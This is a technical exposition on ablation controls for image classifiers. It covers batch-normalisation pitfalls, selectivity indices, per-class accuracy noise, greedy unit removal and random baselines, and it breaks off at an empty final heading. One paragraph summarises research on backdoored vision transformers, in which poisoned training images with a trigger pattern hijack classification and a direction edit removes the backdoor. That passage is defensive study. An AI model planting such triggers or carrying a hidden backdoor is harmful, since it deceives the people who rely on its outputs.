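# Controls and baselines for weight and unit edits in convolutional and vision transformer networks

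## Unit edits, weight edits and the explanations a control must rule out

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and scores each class in a fixed set, such as "truck" or "ski resort". The network transforms the picture step by step, using stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the right class usually gets the highest score, but nobody specifies what the steps in between are for. To find out, researchers propose an interpretation and test it by editing the network. An edit is any deliberate change, made without ordinary retraining, to a trained network's weights or to its activations, the numbers it computes from one particular picture. For example, researchers might propose that one part of the network responds to wheels and that the network uses it to recognise trucks. If that is right, silencing that part should lower accuracy on trucks.

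Almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy somewhere. A drop in accuracy on trucks is evidence of damage to wheel recognition only if comparable damage unrelated to wheels would have caused a smaller drop. Controls and baselines are the comparison edits that test this. Most of the experiments use either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and what counts as "a part" of the network differs between them.

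### Channels and feature maps in a convolutional network

A convolutional layer has many filters. Each filter is a small block of weights that slides across the layer's input and produces one number at every position. These numbers form a grid called the filter's feature map. From the second layer on, the input is a stack of feature maps. The layer convolves each incoming map with a separate two-dimensional slice of the filter and adds up the results (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2022, *Domino Saliency Metrics*). It usually adds a constant, called the bias, to the sum. The result then passes through an activation function, most often ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

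The filter and its map together make one channel, which researchers call a unit in these networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced entire feature maps and called each one a unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network whose last convolutional layer has 512 units by the same count.

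*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a step between the filter's sum and the ReLU. The step subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images during training and are fixed afterwards at values estimated from the training set.

### Tokens and the residual stream in a vision transformer

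The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" model) and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is a token. An additional token, the class token, corresponds to no patch. It starts as a learned vector, and its final state goes to the classifier at the top.

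The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small two-layer network). With z for the tokens entering a layer, the layer computes

z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

where LN, layer normalisation, rescales each token's vector. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP works on each token separately.

The "+ z" terms matter most for editing. Each block adds its output to its input, so the tokens carry a running total through the network, called the residual stream. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the stream as the channel through which a transformer's components exchange information, equal at any depth to the input embeddings plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Removing a block therefore changes one term of the sum but leaves the stream in place.

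A unit in a transformer, meaning one coordinate of an activation vector, is a less natural object than a convolutional channel. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that features in the residual stream may be directions (weighted combinations of many coordinates) rather than single coordinates. For this reason, experiments on transformers often edit directions, tokens or whole blocks.

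### Activation edits and weight edits

An activation edit overwrites or shifts some of a layer's outputs before they reach the next layer, while the network is processing an image. It leaves the stored parameters unchanged, so removing the editing code restores the network's original behavior. The edit can differ from image to image or affect only one corner of the token grid. A weight edit changes the stored parameters, so it applies to every image and location until someone restores them. Morcos and colleagues edited activations, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, edited weights, silencing a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero.

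Karayalçin and colleagues made an activation edit and a weight edit using the same direction. Their networks contained a backdoor. An attacker had added a trigger pattern to some training images and relabelled them, so the trained network put nearly any picture with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same pictures to get a direction r. Their activation edit subtracted r at one layer. Their weight edit replaced each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − r rᵀW (with r scaled to length one), so that no such matrix could write anything along r. Averaged over 33 networks, subtraction across all tokens returned 53.8% of triggered pictures to their true class, and the weight edit returned 64.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. We can infer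 little about the direction itself from the gap between 53.8% and 64.7%, because the activation edit shifts a single layer by a fixed amount while the weight edit removes a component at every layer.

In a convolutional network without normalisation, zeroing a channel's weights and bias comes to the same thing as zeroing its output, since the sum is zero and ReLU leaves zero alone. Batch normalisation breaks the equivalence. After training, the step computes

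y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the frozen mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant. Setting the weights and bias to zero makes x zero, and what comes out is β − γμ/√(σ² + ε). Take μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. The "silenced" channel now outputs 2.5 at every location of every picture, two standard deviations above its own average, and ReLU passes it on. With μ = +2 the result would have been −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The same weight edit can thus switch one channel off and jam another one on.

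To get a true zero, a researcher can overwrite the feature map after the ReLU or zero both γ and β. Persand and colleagues zero both parameters when they prune channels. Zeroing γ alone leaves β, which the next convolution carries forward as a constant except near the padded border, according to *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018).

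This detail affects whether some older results can be interpreted in the usual way. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, zeroed the weights and biases of filters in a VGG-19 with batch normalisation and described this as eliminating the filters' activation. By the formula above, this eliminates the activation only if the normalisation's own parameters were also set to zero or the leftover constant was zero or negative. The method of Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem in their plain AlexNet, but they also applied it to ResNet18, where the same doubt arises because the network has batch normalisation.

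### What to write in place of a removed activation

Ablation overwrites a component's output so that it no longer depends on the input. The replacement value can be zero (zero replacement), the component's average activation over a reference set of images (mean replacement), or its activation on another image drawn at random (resample replacement). Averaging the outcome over many random draws differs from writing the average activation once, a distinction *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes for language models.

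Mean and resampled values remove the information that varies across the reference set but keep what is constant in it, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If the reference set for a wheel channel consisted only of trucks, the mean would still indicate to later layers that wheels are present. The most damaging value has to be found by measurement. Morcos and colleagues found the mean more harmful than zero in their convolutional networks.

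### Five rival explanations for one fall in accuracy

Suppose a convolutional network has a channel that responds most strongly to wheels. (This example is invented, though Zhou and colleagues did find a wheel-selective unit in an AlexNet.) A researcher zeroes the channel's output, and accuracy on trucks falls from 80% to 68%. The researcher proposes that the network recognises trucks partly by their wheels and that this channel carries the evidence. At least five other explanations could also explain the drop.

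| Rival explanation | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| Zeroing any channel would do this. | Random-unit baseline: zero randomly drawn channels, equal in number and from the same layer. |
| Any change of that size would do this. | Size-matched null: apply a perturbation with the same norm and entry point, unrelated to what the channel computed. |
| The value zero is abnormal. | Repeat the edit with the mean and with resampled values. |
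| That layer or location is fragile. | Apply perturbations of equal size at other depths and at other places in the image. |
| All classes fell. | Measure collateral loss, the accuracy lost on classes that the edit was not meant to touch. |

Passing one of these tests does not rule out the other rival explanations. A randomly drawn channel may be almost inactive on trucks, so that zeroing it changes next to nothing. The wheel channel would then beat the random-unit baseline simply by being strongly active, so the size of the edit needs its own control. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, argue for this control on whole blocks because replacing a block's output shifts the residual stream, and some points in a network may be fragile to any shift of that size. The content effect, the part of the damage that depends on what the channel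 computed, is the total damage minus the damage from the size-matched null. If zeroing the wheel channel lowers the truck score by 12 points and the null lowers it by 9, the content effect is 3 points.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain how a replacement value can itself do harm. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the picture, from spoofing, where the new value carries false information or is inconsistent with the rest of the network's computation. With the wheel channel at zero, other channels still respond to tyres and a cargo bed, and the combination may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the activations that reached later layers during training. This is less serious after a ReLU, where a channel normally outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent. A coordinate in a transformer has no such default value, and *How Much Do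 Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero arbitrary for that reason.

The effect of depth on ablation damage is well documented. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones. Meyes and colleagues removed the same shares of filters, from 1% to 25%, from each convolutional layer of VGG-19 and found that the damage varied greatly with depth. If a wheel channel in an early layer were compared with random channels from a late one, any difference could therefore be due to depth rather than to the channel's response to wheels.

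General damage rarely lowers accuracy evenly across classes. When Meyes and colleagues silenced one unit in a small network that reads handwritten digits, overall accuracy dropped by 44.5 points, but the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points, 6 and 8 lost around 30, and the rest lost under 10. Silencing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. The whole pattern of losses therefore has to differ from the pattern that silencing random units produces; a larger drop for trucks than for cats is not enough. The wheel hypothesis also predicts that accuracy should fall for buses and bicycles but not for cats.

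Sampling error is the first explanation to rule out. ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, has 50 validation images per class, so a 12-point fall in accuracy on one class means six fewer photographs classified correctly. That is weak evidence if the researcher chose trucks only after searching a thousand classes for the largest fall.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a unit tests whether it is necessary for a task, which it is if performance suffers without it. Testing whether a set of units is sufficient on its own means keeping those units and replacing everything else in the layer. Bau and colleagues ran both tests on the class "ski resort" in their VGG-16, scoring the network on telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. It scored 53.5% without the 20 units that mattered most to the class, and 77.7% with only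 those 20 left and the other 492 set to zero. The 20 units were therefore close to sufficient for recognizing ski resorts, but keeping only them reduced accuracy over all 365 scene classes to 2.1%.

Necessity and sufficiency often do not coincide. If a network has two wheel channels and either one is sufficient, removing one has almost no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it has no role. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such redundancy can make single-unit ablations misleading. Meyes and colleagues saw signs of it in their digit network, where removing two units together reduced performance by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. Conversely, a channel that detects edges may be necessary for recognizing trucks and nearly everything else without being close to sufficient for any of them.

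Keep-only tests are also a much more drastic edit. Bau and colleagues overwrote 492 of 512 units in theirs, so the replacement value can affect the result far more. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 33% of a transformer's predictions survived such a test when the replacement values were zeros, and 3% survived when they were resampled.

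## Removing single class-selective units: average accuracy against accuracy per class

Many units in a trained classifier respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. In 2018 two groups removed units one at a time to test whether the network uses such a unit to recognise its preferred class, and their conclusions seemed to conflict. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's preference for one class barely predicted how much worse the network performed without it. Zhou and colleagues found that removing one selective unit could lower the accuracy for a single class by 50 percentage points. Most of the disagreement arises because Morcos and colleagues measured performance over all classes together, while Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy for each class.

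### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their measure of preference from neuroscience. For a convolutional channel, they averaged the feature map over all positions to get one number per image, then averaged that number over the test images of each class. The class selectivity of the unit is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

where μ_max is the average for the class that excites the unit most and μ_−max is the average over all other classes. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A wheel channel that averages 3.0 on trucks and 0.5 on other classes scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71.

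Because the index is a ratio, it does not depend on how active the unit is. Averages of 0.03 and 0.005 also give 0.71, although zeroing such a weakly active unit would change very little. The index also barely distinguishes a unit that responds to one class from a unit that responds to several. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit that averages 3.0 on ten dog breeds and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.92. If it averaged 3.0 on only one breed, it would score 0.94. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which should detect such units, and got similar results.

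### Selectivity and damage in three networks

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They zeroed units one at a time and measured the change in test loss, an error score that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. They ranked the units by selectivity and by how much zeroing them raised the loss, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

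In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had minimal effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to have less effect. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The CIFAR-10 figure pools all the layers, so differences in depth alone could produce a negative correlation. In this network, selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell. Early units would therefore be less selective and cause more damage when ablated, even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. In later layers, where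 units are most selective, selectivity did not predict damage.

They concluded that selective units may be unnecessary for good performance and could even be harmful. They also warned that studying a network through its most selective units, or through images generated to excite a single unit, may be misleading. They cautioned that their result might not apply to units that detect features such as wheels, because they had only measured selectivity for classes such as "truck".

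### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. They removed one unit at a time and calculated the fall in accuracy for every class separately. This gives a vector of class drops, with one entry per class. Both validation sets have the same number of images in each class, so the overall drop is the average of the entries:

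overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_C) / C

where d_c is the drop for class c and C is the number of classes.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With 200 validation images for each of the 365 classes, the network classified about 146 fewer of the 73,000 images correctly, including 46 youth hostels and 30 bedrooms. These two classes therefore account for roughly half of the overall drop, although the published accuracies are rounded and the true total could be anywhere from about 73 to 219 images.

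Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points but lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

The results of the two groups are therefore compatible. If removing a unit reduced accuracy on one Places class from 50.6% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.14 percentage points. A unit whose removal lowered accuracy on every class by 0.5 points would lower overall accuracy by the same amount and so rank as more important. Ranking units by the average drop in accuracy favours units that affect many classes, and a highly selective unit is likely to affect only a few.

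Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units from their own AlexNet caused smaller drops in overall accuracy but larger drops in the worst-affected class. This is strong evidence for specialisation, because removing units that mattered more in general would have caused larger drops on both measures.

Averaging explains less when there are few classes. In CIFAR-10, a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to see. The negative correlation in that network probably has more to do with depth and perhaps with batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks unless they stated otherwise, and found that it made channels less selective. The basic AlexNet of Zhou and colleagues had none, and when they added it, the largest drops in class accuracy shrank in every convolutional layer.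 Randomly switching off half of the last convolutional layer's channels during training reduced the drops in that layer even more, but increased them in the layer before it. Training therefore partly determines how much a class depends on a single unit.

### Noise in the largest class drop

Zhou and colleagues summarised each vector by its largest entry, which they called the max class accuracy drop. The largest of several hundred noisy numbers is usually well above zero, even if the unit has no special role in any class.

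To estimate how large the largest drop in class accuracy could be by chance, suppose that removing a unit changes the outcome for 4% of images at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Each image then adds 1 to the number of errors with probability 0.02 and subtracts 1 with probability 0.02. The variance per image is 0.04, so the drop in accuracy for a class with n images has a standard deviation of √(0.04/n). The largest of 365 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it.

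| | Places | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 365 | 1,000 |
| Validation images per class | 200 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of one class drop | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Expected largest drop from noise alone | about 4 points | about 9 points |

The normal approximation gives a slightly low figure for ImageNet. With 50 images per class, each image accounts for 2 percentage points of that class's accuracy, and an exact calculation gives an expected largest drop of about 10 points.

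The bed unit's 23-point drop is far above this level, even allowing for a search through every unit in the layer. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, so there are 93,440 combinations of unit and class on Places, and noise alone would make the largest drop among them about 6 points. Noise also seems unlikely to explain the finding that more than half of the units, when removed individually, lower accuracy on some class by over 10 points. For noise alone to produce an expected largest drop of 10 points on Places, about 23% of the images would have to change outcome. But on ImageNet 4% is enough, so a largest drop of 10 points there would not be evidence that a unit is specialised.

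The 4% figure is an assumption, but researchers can measure the real rate. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a prediction flip rate, the share of images for which the network's top-scoring class changes after an ablation. The flip rate includes changes from one wrong class to another, so it is an upper limit on the rate that matters for accuracy.

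Even with a measured rate, the formula would probably underestimate the noise. Repeating an ablation changes the same images in the same way, so chance enters through the validation set, which happens to contain some photographs that the network only just classifies correctly. Similar photographs tend to change together, and some classes contain more borderline cases than others. Both effects increase the largest drop. Researchers therefore need a separate null distribution for the largest drop, which they can obtain by removing many random units from the same layer, one at a time, and recording the largest class drop for each. A selective unit's largest drop is unusual only if few of the random units reach it.

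The null distribution needs many random draws because the effects of random removals vary widely. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), ablating a group of 140 illusion-sensitive channels reduced a measure of the network's response to the illusion by 43.8%. Across 500 random sets of 140 channels, the average reduction was 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and 95% of the results lay between −21.4% and 28.2%. About four of the 500 random sets reduced the measure at least as much as the chosen channels did (empirical p = 0.008). A comparison with a single random set could have made the effect look much larger or much smaller.

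Comparing a unit with random units shows only whether that unit is unusual, because if most units in a layer are specialised, the random ones are too. To test whether units in general are specialised, Zhou and colleagues compared them with random directions. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated the result back, which removes a random combination of units instead of a single unit. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the largest drops in accuracy on a single class were smaller for random directions than for units. Noise in the maximum alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the maximum is taken over the same classes and images in both cases. However, the comparison does not match each unit with a direction that carries the same amount of activation, so some units may have ranked high because their activations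 were large.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing the class before the ablation. The standard deviation in the table then applies directly, and a drop of 5 points on Places would already be notable. If they have no prediction, they can use half of the validation images to find the class with the largest drop and the other half to measure the drop for that class.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, using properties of the unit such as its selectivity for each class. They trained it on units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others, where it predicted the right class out of 365 between 38% and 39% of the time. Part of this success could come from a few fragile classes that lost the most accuracy under many different ablations, but such success would be unlikely if the worst-hit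 class were mostly a matter of chance.

The class-drop vector also gives a rough check on its own noise. If noise raises and lowers class accuracy equally often, the largest gain should be about as big as the largest drop caused by noise. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit slightly raised accuracy for some classes, which had no meaningful connection to what the unit detected.

### Deleting selective units from AlexNet and VGG-19

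Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that removing a selective unit could even improve performance. They worked mainly on the two fully connected layers before the output layer in AlexNet and VGG-19, each with 4,096 units. A unit in these layers produces a single number instead of a feature map. They deleted units one at a time by setting their weights and biases to zero.

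On average, deleting a unit made the networks slightly worse. In the first of the two AlexNet layers, the median increase in loss was 0.053%. Deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. The correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was −0.43 in that layer and −0.09 in the second, compared with −0.32 and −0.10 in the two VGG-19 layers. Deleting one highly selective AlexNet unit lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.293%.

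These changes are very small, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the network classifies more images correctly. Kanda and colleagues also tested only the five images per class that the networks recognised best. Such images are usually far from the point where the network would change its answer, so the results may not hold for harder photographs.

To look at individual classes, the researchers then selected the 597 units in AlexNet's first fully connected layer that had above-median selectivity and whose deletion lowered the overall loss. Deleting these units typically raised the loss on the preferred class and lowered it on the others, so the collateral loss was negative. The improvement on other classes is partly a result of the selection. Almost all of the images belong to other classes, so deleting a unit could hardly lower the overall loss without lowering theirs. The harm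 to the preferred class is more informative because the selection did not favour it. It agrees with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that selective units can help with particular classes while contributing little to average accuracy.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a unit tests a network that developed with that unit in place. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos addressed this question by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

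loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean is taken over the units in each layer, then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Each setting had 20 networks, trained from different random starting points.

Without the extra term, ResNet18 reached 51.57% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and had a mean selectivity of 0.35. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or lower. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

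Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. A strong extra loss term might interfere with learning regardless of what it rewards, so the useful comparison is between terms of equal strength and opposite sign. At a strength of 2, networks trained against selectivity were about 6% more accurate than networks trained for it.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading selective signals over combinations of units, where the index would not detect them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These were more selective than single units, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, which suggests that selectivity had not just moved from single units to combinations.

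The experiment shows that a convolutional network can classify images well with much less selectivity than it normally develops, but it does not rule out that an ordinary network uses its selective units. A network that has a bed unit may depend on it to recognise bedrooms, even if a network trained without one can recognise them in another way. Leavitt and Morcos also judged their networks by overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of accuracy on individual classes.

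In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, studied ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (the first pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last of the network's four main stages. Penalising selectivity from the start reduced final accuracy. The same penalty had little effect if it began after the first epoch, even though it was four times as strong as the strongest penalty tolerated in earlier experiments. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective units in the early and middle stages of a trained network are mostly remnants of early training.

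They also removed channels from ten fully trained networks, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing random channels reduced overall accuracy more in the first three stages, while removing selective channels reduced it more in the last stage. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and accuracy loss in later layers when they removed channels one at a time. Redundancy between channels might explain the difference. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a similar pattern in an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues, who found that selectivity appeared beneficial only when they removed units cumulatively.

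### Experiments from 2026

Recent work has moved from single units to groups and looked for better ways to predict which units matter. Selectivity describes what makes a unit active, but the effect of removing the unit also depends on what later layers do with its output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect directly, using gradients to calculate how much each channel raised or lowered the network's highest class score. They found that a highly active channel in ResNet-50 could lower the score. Such a channel might look important for a class because it is active, but removing it would help the network recognise that class.

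Melander and colleagues then grouped channels that made similar contributions to the output, and compared these groups with ones based on activation. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, eliminating recognition of the target class took fewer removals when they chose channels by contribution rather than by activation. They also tracked accuracy on one other class, chosen at random, to measure harm beyond the target class. Choosing by contribution worked less well in a vision transformer, but still better than choosing by activation.

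*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports results for an audio network that are similar to those of Zhou and colleagues. Switching off 22 units selective for angry and happy speech reduced accuracy on those two classes, with only minor changes for other emotions. Switching off random units caused smaller changes scattered over all the classes.

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) tested selectivity for a feature, which Morcos and colleagues had left open. The feature was speckle, a grainy noise that worsens the reconstructions of a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. Singh and Krishna identified 36 units that responded selectively to speckle, ran the network on clean and noisy versions of the same scenes, and copied the clean activations of chosen units into the noisy run. If the selective units caused the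 damage, restoring their clean activations should have improved the reconstructions.

It made them slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the lost quality. Restoring 64 other units in the first MLP block recovered 44.1%, compared with 0.2% to 5.1% for three random sets of 64 from the same block. Singh and Krishna chose the 64 units on one set of scenes and tested them on another, so the result does not have the selection problem that affects the largest class drop.

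Depth explains part of the difference, since intervening in the first MLP block was most effective and only three of the 36 selective units were there. When equal numbers of units were compared in deeper layers, units chosen by their estimated effect on the reconstruction recovered 18.8%, and selective units recovered −3.1%. These figures measure repair, which is a different test from removal. Restoring the speckle detectors makes them indicate a clean image while the rest of the network still processes a noisy one, and this mismatch could itself do some harm.

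## Removing the most important units for one class, and random units for comparison

Most classes depend on several units, so researchers have also removed units in groups, starting with those whose removal most reduces accuracy on a particular class. Removing a group lowers that accuracy much further than removing a single unit usually does. The natural comparison is to remove the same number of random units. However, searching a layer for the most damaging units also picks some that look damaging only by chance, and the random units have not been selected this way.

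### Greedy removal in AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet trained on Places, which has 256 units. For a given class, they first removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most. They then tested each of the remaining 255 units, removed the most damaging one, and continued in the same way. This is a greedy search, which picks the best unit at each step without checking whether a different combination would do more damage. Finding ten units this way takes 2,515 tests per class, whereas testing every possible set of ten would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁷.

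The following results are averages over separate searches for each class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points. Removing ten, or 4% of the layer's units, lowered it by more than 40 points, from 50.6% in the intact network to less than 11%. Removing a random sequence of units made a negligible difference.

The random sequence shows that AlexNet is not so fragile that removing any ten of these units would ruin its recognition of a class. It does not show how much of the 28 or 40 points comes from the search.

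### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues used a simpler method to choose units in their VGG-16 network, which was also trained on Places. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer individually, ranked the units by the damage to one class, and then removed the top-ranked units together. This takes only 512 tests per class, but redundant units, such as two that both detect snow, can all rank low. A greedy search could find the second unit after removing the first.

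For the class "ski resort", the four highest-ranked units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort experiment for all 365 classes and found similar results. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered the two-way score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. They concluded that each unit is important to a specific set of classes and that the network breaks scene recognition into simpler problems, such as detecting snow.

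Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, was more cautious. Removing a unit that responds to hats reduces accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, possibly because the network can no longer detect caps and helmets. Bau called such evidence circumstantial because a classifier's output does not show which objects it can still detect without the unit. He gave this as a reason for turning to networks that generate images.

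### Two accuracy scores on different scales

The drops in the two columns of the table are not comparable because they come from different tests. The ski-resort column comes from a two-way test in which ski resorts and all other scenes count equally, and the score could fall by only about 31 points before reaching chance. The other column comes from a 365-way test averaged over all classes, where even a complete failure on ski resorts would lower the score by less than 0.3 points. We therefore cannot infer from drops of 27.9 and 0.7 points how much more the removal harmed recognition of ski resorts than of other scenes.

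The two-way score may understate the damage to ski resorts. It averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the second share did not change, the first must have fallen by about 56 points.

The all-scene score also hides some loss in other classes. Allowing for rounding, a fall from 53.3% to 52.6% on 36,500 validation images means about 220 to 290 fewer correct classifications. Only 100 of those images show ski resorts, so at least about 120 of the lost images must belong to other classes. This loss would be trivial if spread evenly over 364 classes, but it could be concentrated in a few snowy or mountainous scenes.

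A like-for-like comparison would use the 365-way test throughout. Researchers would report the share of ski resort images classified correctly before and after the removal, and the same two figures for each of the other 364 classes. They would also report how often the network mislabels other scenes as ski resorts, because accuracy on the ski resort class does not count these errors.

An experiment on VGG-16 trained on ImageNet illustrates the problem. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by their importance to the class "hognose snake". They measured importance without ablation, by how consistently the strongest activations in a unit's feature map formed similar spatial patterns across pictures of the snake. When they removed units starting with the least important,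 accuracy on the snake rose from 58% to 92% by the time 96% of the units were gone, then dropped to zero as they removed the rest.

These figures include only pictures of hognose snakes, so a network that labelled every picture "hognose snake" would score 100%. The rise to 92% may only mean that the reduced network gives this label more readily. Removing units in the opposite order lowered accuracy to 9% after 17 units, and the loss on the class peaked at 8.53, higher than the 7.26 measured with the whole layer set to zero. A likely reason is that the remaining units still supported other classes and pushed the network towards wrong answers.

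The two-way test of Bau and colleagues penalises false alarms only mildly. A network that recognised 75% of ski resorts but also labelled 20% of all other scenes as ski resorts would score 77.5%, almost the same as the 77.7% that VGG-16 scores with only its 20 most important units. Yet on the 36,500 validation images, 7,280 of that network's 7,355 "ski resort" labels would be wrong. The VGG-16 score therefore shows that the 20 units carry much of the information that separates ski resorts from other scenes, but not that the reduced network could pick out ski resorts reliably.

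### Why random units are a weak comparison

The earlier estimate of noise in class drops also shows how much damage a search can appear to find by chance. Suppose again that no unit has a special role and each removal changes the outcome for 4% of images at random, so that the drop for a Places class varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Among 256 units, the five largest drops would be about 4.0, 3.5, 3.3, 3.1 and 3.0 points. If the drops add up, a search would find five units that together seem to lower the class's accuracy by about 17 points.

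On average, removing five random units from this imaginary network would not change its accuracy on the class. Neither would removing the five chosen units, if the researchers tested on new images. The whole difference between chosen and random units would come from choosing and testing on the same images. If outcomes changed for 1% of images instead of 4%, the spurious drop would still be about 8 points.

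Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns that using the same data to select measurements and then to analyse them distorts the results and invalidates statistical tests, unless the results are inherently independent of the selection.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on validation images and described no separate images for choosing which units to remove, so their 28-point figure is probably too high, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Removing different units tends to affect the same borderline images, so spurious drops would not add up fully. Noise is also unlikely to explain most of the effect, because Zhou and colleagues could often predict from a unit's properties which class its removal would damage most.

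Testing on new images removes the inflation, but random units remain a weak comparison because some units matter more than others and a search finds them. About two-thirds of random sets of ten would contain none of the ten units that the search chose. If removing the chosen units does more damage on new images than removing random ones, the chosen units matter more to the class than typical units do, but they might matter just as much to every other class.

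### Stronger comparisons

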